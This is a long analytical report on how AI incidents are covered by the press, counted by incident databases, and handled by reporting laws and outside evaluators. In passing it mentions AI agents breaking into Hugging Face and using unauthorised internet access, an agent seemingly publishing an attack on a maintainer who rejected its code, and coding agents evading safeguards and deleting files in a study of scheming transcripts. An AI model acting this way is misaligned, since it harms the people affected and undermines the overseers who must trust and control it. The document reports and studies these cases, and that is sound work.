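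News outlets around the world repeated the story at the start of June. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke". The scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and nobody had run it, even on a computer. Most reporters quoted their source accurately but made the mistake of publishing a remarkable claim before anyone had confirmed that the test took place.

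Medicine has better measurements of where exaggeration starts. For *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases* (BMJ, 2014), Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each one with the paper it described and the resulting news stories, 668 in all.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
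|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers that went beyond the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A claim of cause based on a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A claim about humans based on animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists evidently added some of the exaggeration, but far more often it was already in the press release. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage, so universities seem to have gained little from them. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. The researchers also measured exaggeration against the journal papers, so they would have missed any that began there.

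That last limit matters for AI because a system card is both the scientific report on a product and publicity for it. The GPT-4 story fits the pattern in the table because OpenAI made the most important omissions. The Claude story fits it less well because Anthropic stated the main conditions and headline writers left them out.

Reporters also rely on companies for their subjects. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures predate ChatGPT and don't measure whether the stories were accurate.

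In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (2024), business students Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian used software to group the news reports in the AI Incident Database by subject. Reports about robots were prominent from 2015 to 2018 and then declined, while reports about chatbots and other generative AI surged in 2023. Chen and colleagues interpret the decline as a change in journalists' interests, so it isn't proof that robots became safer.

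### What news outlets stand to gain

News outlets need readers, and alarming headlines attract somewhat more of them. In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. Across about 105,000 headlines, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. The effect was small and came from one unusual website, but it gives editors a reason to prefer "blackmail" to "a contrived test" in a headline.

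Reporters also work under time pressure. Anthropic released the 120-page system card on the same day as Claude Opus 4, and Axios and Fortune had published articles about the blackmail test by the next day. Developers can give selected reporters more time to read by briefing them in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time. But a reporter who depends on these briefings has a reason not to annoy the company. The effect on coverage is hard to measure because nobody can count the critical stories that reporters decided not to write.

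Many publishers now have money at stake too. Some have licensed their work to OpenAI and may want it to prosper. They include the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axel Springer (which owns Business Insider and Politico), News Corp (The Wall Street Journal) and Condé Nast (Wired and Ars Technica). The News Corp deal, signed in 2024, was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. OpenAI has also funded local newsrooms at Axios. Other publishers have sued AI companies and may benefit if the defendants look reckless. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, sued OpenAI in 2025.

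News outlets' commercial interests are hard to detect in their coverage. The Wall Street Journal exposed the break-ins by Google's models, which did not harm OpenAI, a partner of the Journal's owner. But Axios led its coverage of the Hugging Face reports with OpenAI's missed warnings, despite receiving money from OpenAI.

Haste and convenience can do more obvious damage. In February 2026 an AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a free software library, and the volunteer engineer Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then seemingly published an article attacking him. Ars Technica's 13 February story about the episode attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh, who pointed out that they were not his. Two days later the site withdrew the story. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes a note in which Ars Technica's editor-in-chief,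 Ken Fisher, admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations. Fisher called it "a serious failure of our standards".

According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, Ars Technica's rules required clear labels on AI-generated material. Futurism reported that the site had dismissed the senior AI reporter involved, Benj Edwards. The invented quotations did not make the underlying incident false, and nothing suggests that they served a commercial partner. The site corrected them quickly because the man it had misquoted noticed and complained. When the press misdescribes a model test, only the developer is in a position to do the same, and it will presumably complain only about errors that hurt it.

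Some accounts describe the incident with more certainty than others. Futurism wrote that the agent "seemingly" published the attack, whereas Lynch and colleagues present it as a real-world warning sign and state that the agent acted to coerce Shambaugh into changing his decision.

### What reporters uncovered

Companies would have disclosed less without the press. In July 2024 The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI at the time, reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI's executives had told employees in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data. In August 2025 Reuters, which licenses its news to Meta, revealed an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed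 the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it.

The lawsuit does not mean the first story was false, and the second story was published despite the licence. In 2026, reporters also added information about Google's break-ins and Modal to the public record.

These stories came from people and documents rather than the companies' announcements, which makes them valuable but sometimes hard to check. Meta confirmed that its document was real, but the Financial Times had no such confirmation for its account of the AI agent's part in Amazon's outage.

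## How incident databases turn news into counts

Researchers who want to know how often AI causes harm usually start with one of three public catalogues: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository or the OECD's monitor. All three draw on published news, as *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) notes, so they miss most of what companies hide and what journalists don't cover. Each also has its own rules for what counts as one event, and those rules can change a total severalfold.

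### Three ways to build a catalogue

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, maintains the AI Incident Database. The database held 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It opened in 2020 with support from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large technology companies. According to the database's account of its history, its compilers found some of the early entries by searching Google and reading promising links on the first three pages of results.

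Today the database relies on people who send in articles, most of whom submit stories they happen to come across. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions through about mid-2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors.

Editors then apply a five-question test set out by Atherton and McGregor. They ask whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system was involved, whether it helped cause the harm, whether anyone suffered harm or narrowly escaped it, and whether the evidence is adequate. To answer the third question, they consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company's AI project leaks employee data because of ordinary faulty access controls, the leak fails the test. Reports of a danger without an event are filed separately as "issues". By December 2022, a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue, according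 to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022).

The editors treat later news about an event as part of the same incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the editors add the regulator's notice to the existing entry. But they may create one entry for a coordinated campaign and another for a well-documented event within it, so even this database can count some harm twice.

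Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, started the AIAAIC Repository in 2019. AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", a wider scope than the other two catalogues have. People also choose its entries.

The OECD uses software for most of the process of turning news into counts. It develops its incident monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and gets its news from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Another model writes each entry's title and summary and labels the type of harm, using three articles chosen largely by their publishers' prominence.

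In 2025 all of these models came from OpenAI, including when they were used to help classify whether news about the company's own products described a harm. Nobody appears to have tested whether this affects the results, though running a competitor's model on the same articles would be an easy check.

The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event, although a model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones and can merge them. A death, the lawsuit that follows and the settlement could therefore become three entries in the monitor, while the AI Incident Database would have one. The OECD replaced its sorting software in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries, so differences between counts from before and after that date may partly reflect the new software.

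### Why the totals differ

By about the middle of 2026 the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents. The OECD's monitor listed 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards.

For their study of securities filings, Allmendinger and colleagues tried to count each event in the three catalogues once. They removed OECD entries that described no actual harm or no real role for AI, and used a language model to merge entries about the same event. This left 9,001 incidents. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872, and the other 6,129 were incidents from the OECD's monitor for which the researchers found no match in those two catalogues.

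Human editors evidently miss many events that make the news. But the count of 6,129 probably still includes duplicates. The researchers mainly compared entries dated within 45 days of each other, and they instructed the model to keep entries separate in unclear cases because "a wrong merge erases an incident".

The gap is even wider for some subjects. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, assembled 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47.

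Counts also differ because databases label incidents differently. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) looked for incidents affecting workers. The OECD's monitor labelled 600 American incidents from January 2023 to July 2024 as affecting them. The AI Incident Database had no such label, so Ledford searched its whole collection for terms such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results and kept 57 incidents.

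The two figures cover different periods and places, and they measure different things. The OECD's label included engineers under pressure to build AI systems, and 35% of the 600 incidents were threats of future harm. Many incidents concerned arts and entertainment, at a time when Hollywood strikes were in the news. An official who used the label to identify workers harmed by AI would partly be measuring which workers get press attention.

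Dates and company names are also less reliable than they look. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both the date the harm began and the date a database listed for it, the listed date was typically 117 days later. For a quarter of these incidents it was more than 485 days later, enough to put a harm in the wrong year on a chart.

The AI Incident Database listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers in the hijacking of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant. Its definition of a deployer includes anyone who intentionally uses a system, so a ranking of deployers would mix companies with criminals. Automated labeling adds errors too, and the developers of one tool that uses a language model to label incidents acknowledge in a post for the database that it still misclassifies some of them.

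### The reporting funnel

Mengesha and colleagues, who include the AI Incident Database's founder, Sean McGregor, describe the route into a database as a funnel with six stages. Someone must detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. A record of the harm must survive and reach someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

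A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States is likely to pass every stage. A credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably will not, because no single victim can afford to pursue the case and no journalist hears about it.

The biases at each stage multiply, so the funnel can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

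Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, and the harm rate is the number of harms per use. Each p is the chance that a harm that reaches a stage also passes it.

An invented example with four stages shows how misleading the result can be.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the system | 1,000,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Actual harms** | **1,000** | **800** |
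| Chance that someone detects the harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that someone discloses it | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the press covers it | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the database admits it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Recorded incidents** | **10** | **24** |

The database's count more than doubles, although the number of harms has fallen by a fifth and each use has become half as risky. The database recorded 1% of harms in the first year. Anyone who assumed the same rate for the second year would estimate 2,400 harms, three times the true figure. A count may also stay flat while harms increase if reporters lose interest in a familiar kind of failure.

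Companies have the most influence over disclosure. If two developers cause the same number of harms, but one discloses 30% of them and the other 10%, the more open developer will have about three times as many entries. The batches of incidents OpenAI published in autumn 2026 would have raised that year's count even if its agents had not become more dangerous.

Incident counts also depend on the amount of AI news. In a presentation on its monitor, the OECD reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related news events was stable. The rise may therefore largely reflect the growth of AI news. But a stable share does not rule out that AI became more harmful, because more harms would also produce more AI news.

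The formula also assumes that each harm produces at most one entry. But one harm can produce several entries, and one entry can cover thousands of harms.

### Counting chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tested their approach on conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compared the number of these conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The results depended heavily on the source and the counting method.

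| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms estimated from those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| OECD cases left after removing duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |
| Relevant conversations, estimated from usage data | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response, estimated from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million |

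Almost all of the jump in the second row comes from two composite stories, one about harmful chatbot characters and the other based on a statistic that OpenAI itself published about its users. Publishing that statistic helped raise the count by a factor of thousands, although a user who shows signs of suicidal thinking does not necessarily get a harmful reply.

Atherton and McGregor's current guide tells editors to leave out most aggregate claims that do not describe a particular episode, though it allows exceptions.

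For the last two rows, the researchers started from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied it to an estimate of all American chatbot users, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's published tests of its models on difficult conversations about self-harm to estimate that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

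On these figures, the number of relevant conversations tripled while the number with a bad response rose by a factor of about 1.7, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers use the term "mitigating" for this trend, in which total harm rises but harm per conversation falls.

That conclusion depends mostly on OpenAI's own measurement of its newer models, which the researchers assumed also held for every competitor. They calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses, so dividing bad responses by conversations mostly returns that share. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing progress while it faced lawsuits over suicides. Its models may well have improved, but the calculation can't confirm it.

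The researchers put the probability of "mitigating" at 59%, of a trend in which both use and harm per use are rising at 10%, and of no clear answer at 32%. They based these estimates on rough guesses about the size of the errors and assumed that errors in either direction were equally likely. That assumption would be wrong if a developer's tests made its own products look better than they are.

### What a better method can do

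The self-harm study illustrates Mengesha and colleagues' alternative to raw counts. They start with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and what period is covered. They then estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how fast each is growing. They give no answer if the evidence is too weak, for example when experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100.

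They prefer trends to totals because a constant bias cancels out in comparisons between years. If a database catches 1% of harms in both years and its entries double, harms have doubled too. But reporting rates can change. In the invented example, the database caught 1% of harms one year and 3% the next, and the burst of company disclosures in 2026 may have caused a similar shift.

The method also needs data that often do not exist. The researchers could not reach a classification for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. For fraud with cloned voices, they reached one only by using a poor measure of exposure, because nobody knows how many people the fraudsters targeted. Comparing whole years can also hide a rise and fall within a year.

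In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI incidents relative to use, much as road deaths are counted per mile driven. They combined entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on harmful content and banned accounts into one index of incidents. A second index measured use by combining user numbers, messages, computing and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year but use grew far faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the sources.

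The finding is less secure than that consistency suggests. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database increasingly misses incidents as AI becomes routine, which would lower the ratio even if AI had become no safer. The company figures are also hard to interpret, because a developer that looks harder for misuse will ban more accounts. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which benefits if insurers believe that AI risks are manageable, although the same report warns that the worst losses are growing.

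### Missing logs

A database entry can record what happened without giving the cause. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that existing databases depend on public information and voluntary contributions, so they usually lack an agent's instructions, its written reasoning and the log of its actions.

When an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger, it may have misunderstood the request or obeyed instructions that an attacker hid on a web page. The developer may also have failed to filter out such instructions. These causes need different fixes, but a news story might describe all of them as a data leak. Ezell and colleagues say that to tell the causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documents about the system, access to the system itself, and details of the tools the agent used.

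For example, an entry on the Hugging Face break-in based on the July coverage would have recorded an attempt to steal answers, because outside investigators had not yet published what they found in the agents' reasoning.

### Searching social media instead

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, tried to find incidents without relying on the press. They collected 183,420 transcripts that X users had posted, as screenshots or as links to shared chats, and searched them for signs of scheming. They scored the evidence in each on a nine-point scale, kept those that scored at least five and removed duplicates. That left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

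This method picks up failures too technical or too minor for a newspaper, such as a coding agent that evades a safeguard and deletes files. It can also work within minutes, while a conventional database may take weeks or months to add a report. Transcripts contain at least part of what the AI system wrote, which news stories often leave out.

But the method replaces the biases of the press with those of X. The researchers chose the site because many of its users work with AI or are interested in AI safety. These users are more likely to notice odd behaviour by a coding agent and to know which words to use when they post about it. Someone who wrongly lost their benefits because of an algorithm has no transcript to share. Screenshots can also be faked, though the researchers consider links to shared chats reliable.

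Monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose by a factor of only 1.7. This is useful evidence that more discussion alone does not explain the increase. The comparison does not account for growth in the use of AI agents, so it cannot show that each agent became more likely to misbehave. The 698 incidents also include "scheming-related" behaviour that involves no deception, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

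### What the databases are good for

One well-documented entry is enough to prove that a kind of harm occurs. Readers still have to check the evidence, because the AI Incident Database records allegations and the OECD's software can misclassify a demonstration as an attack, as it nearly did with PromptLock.

The databases can also provide a minimum count. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates gives a reasonable lower bound for most of them. This minimum is safest after someone has removed the duplicates, tests and composite stories. For self-harm in 2025, the OECD's monitor supports a minimum of three cases, not 77.

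Incident databases may be most dependable as an index to documents. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to preserve the full text of each source and, where possible, to base each entry on an accessible primary document, such as a court filing, a recall notice or a company disclosure. Readers who doubt an entry can then read its sources.

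## What reporting laws and outside investigators change

Incident databases can collect only what somebody has already published. Reporting laws can yield more information because they require companies to tell officials what they know, and some developers now let outsiders examine their internal records. Neither guarantees that the public learns anything, because most AI reporting laws keep the reports confidential and developers can remove evidence from what outside investigators publish.

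### Who has to report and who reads the reports

The table compares the main AI reporting laws and bills with two older systems, from aviation and automated driving.

| System and status | Who reports what | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Nothing by default |
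| EU AI Act, Article 73 (mostly waiting on other rules) | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure | National authorities | Nothing by default |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of the largest models report critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
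| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | Large developers report safety incidents | 72 hours | A new state office | An annual report by that office |
| H.R. 9333 (bill in the US Congress) | Anyone who chooses to report AI flaws | None | NIST, the US standards agency | A planned national database |
| H.R. 9477 (bill in the US Congress) | Developers that the government designates report incidents, near misses and dangerous abilities | 7 days | The Department of Commerce | Nothing; leaders in Congress are told |
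| Aviation Safety Reporting System (running since 1976) | Pilots, controllers and others report whatever worries them | 10 days, to qualify for protection | NASA | Reports without names |
| US crash-reporting order (since 2021) | Makers and operators of automated cars report crashes | 5 days for severe crashes | The road safety regulator | Crash data, with some details withheld |

Under the EU's definition, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 sets no fixed deadline for reporting, but a voluntary code of practice does. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety, the code requires a report within 2 to 15 days, an update every four weeks and a final report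 within 60 days of resolving the incident. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 73 covers systems such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has moved to postpone its rules for these systems to December 2027 or later, so the article will probably have little effect before then.

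In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal plans for responding to incidents, but having such plans does not commit a company to reporting incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets a high threshold for reportable incidents. The theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at Hugging Face by hundreds of AI agents could therefore fall below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline, but amendments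 brought its definitions close to California's.

Congress has two competing bills before it. H.R. 9333 would create a voluntary reporting programme with common definitions and a national database (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). Three House members introduced it on 18 June 2026 (U.S. Congress, *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2026). A week later, H.R. 9477, which would make reporting compulsory, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026).

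The bill that would make reporting compulsory, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), covers far more than California's law. A designated developer would have to report a model that tries to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if nobody is harmed. It would also have to report near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented harm, and models that could greatly help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. The bill exempts misbehaviour that appears only in a test designed to produce it, unless it indicates how the model acts in use. The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

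OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal shows how much these definitions matter. California's deadline probably never applied, because nobody was hurt. Under H.R. 9477, if the government had designated OpenAI's model, the company would have had to report the breach within a week of documenting it, about three weeks before it told Australia. But the report would have gone to the US Department of Commerce, and the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the victim.

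The same bill might have produced a warning before the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had reported its agents' unauthorised internet access within seven days of a team noticing it in May, officials would have known about it more than five weeks before the break-in. But the duty begins only when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, and at OpenAI some people saw the signs while others later had to interpret them.

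H.R. 9477 is also meant to keep fear of lawsuits from silencing companies. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. Governments could not use a report to regulate that developer, but they could act on it to prevent a danger to the public. Victims could still sue using evidence from elsewhere. The drafters evidently expect companies to be more candid with officials if the reports stay secret. The public would then depend on those officials to decide whether to disclose a danger.

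### Aviation's confidential reports

In American aviation, airlines must report accidents to federal investigators, while pilots, controllers and mechanics can voluntarily report errors and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system was created after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

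NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has no power to punish anyone and removes names and identifying details before publishing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, normally waives the fine or suspension for an accidental violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports. NASA cautions readers not to use them to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

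In a survey of early proposals for AI incident reporting, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote Kris Shrishak's 2023 plan to copy this approach for AI near misses. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and simple, and those who report would get limited immunity from fines. A trusted third party, not a regulator, would keep the database. H.R. 9333 is the closest of the current bills to this plan, although it would have a government agency keep the database.

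The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots who report a mistake mainly fear losing their licence, and a waiver removes that fear. AI companies also fear losing customers, which a regulator can't prevent. They are also harder to keep anonymous. Only a few companies could have run hundreds of agents that broke into another firm, whereas thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so readers might identify the company from the event alone. Confidential reporting seems to suit individual engineers better than companies, because an engineer's position is more like a pilot's.

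### Crash reports from automated cars

Automated driving offers the best test so far of compulsory AI incident reporting. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or an advanced driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot, was running during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, but have had five days since June 2025. They face fines of more than $20,000 a day for each violation.

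The order created a public record that would not otherwise exist, including many minor crashes that no newspaper would cover. But companies may ask the regulator to withhold three details as confidential business information:

- the version of the driving system
- whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for
- the written description of the crash

For years Tesla claimed confidentiality for nearly all of its crash descriptions, while Waymo, which runs robotaxis, published its own. Readers could count Tesla's reported crashes but could not tell what had happened in them. The regulator could read the full reports, so the order informed officials much better than it informed the public.

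Even when the law requires companies to report crashes, their counts are not comparable. A car that automatically sends crash data to its maker will produce more reports than one whose maker hears about a crash only if the owner complains. Companies can also report late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

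#### Cruise's missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In meetings the next day, its staff played officials a video instead of describing what the car had done, and in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

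Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before some of those meetings. The firm blamed poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no plan to deceive them. The finding about employees reflected badly on Cruise, even though Cruise was paying for the investigation.

| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
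|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Lost its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000, with an admission that it had filed a false report |

The payments totaled about $2.1 million, less than half a percent of the $478 million that General Motors reported to investors in connection with Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage because Cruise could no longer run its business in California.

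The reporting order made Cruise's omission an offence and let prosecutors charge the company over a false document, though it did not make Cruise candid. AI developers face weaker consequences in the United States. The maximum penalty under California's AI law is $1 million per violation, less than NHTSA's fine, and developers need no permit that a state could suspend. Officials could also compare Cruise's account with a video and with what other agencies knew, but they may have nothing to compare with an AI developer's report about its own test.

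#### The data in the Benavides case

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

The car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. When the victims' lawyers asked for the data, Tesla said it could not find any. The lawyers hired a hacker who specialised in Tesla's computers, and he recovered evidence of the upload from the car. Tesla then found the data on its own servers. The company's lawyers called its handling of the data clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything.

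In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The jury awarded the damages over the car and how Tesla had presented it, not over the missing data, although jurors heard about that dispute.

The crash happened two years before the reporting order, but the order would not have settled the argument, because a crash report contains the company's description and the lawyers needed the underlying record. They got it because a court could compel Tesla to hand it over and because the car had kept traces that Tesla did not control. Even so, the case took more than six years. Someone harmed by an AI model that runs on a developer's servers would usually have no comparable physical object to examine.

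### Who chooses the auditor

When a company's own report can't be fully trusted, an outside auditor can check it, but the company often chooses and pays that auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured the effect of this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution. Factories had always picked and paid these auditors themselves. Researchers changed this arrangement for two years at a random half of 473 factories. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

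Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particles in the air, and their readings clustered just below that limit. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false pass.

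The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements. AI assessments are also much harder to repeat than a pollution reading, which a second engineer can take again at the same chimney. Two careful investigators might reasonably disagree about why a model misbehaved. The experiment does show that auditors can report very different results when somebody other than the client chooses and pays them.

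### The terms for investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR had started work, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November.

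| Investigator | Scope | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets its own priorities within it | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models undermine human control | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
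| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | OpenAI can redact non-public information; no results on models it uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR has the best policy on payment. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers provide access and free use of their models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce makes the same commitment for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing.

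Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that it has also engaged as an evaluator. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A firm with that much future business at stake resembles the old auditors in Gujarat more than the new ones.

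Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because the developers still choose the investigators. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who takes part, screening them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Even unpaid investigators may be tactful to stay on good terms with developers, as METR acknowledged after the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI gives its assessors less freedom than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Those messages would be especially useful for investigating an incident. The question at OpenAI after July was who had known about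 the warning signs, which staff conversations were more likely to reveal than a model's test results.

The rules for quoting employees are strict too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

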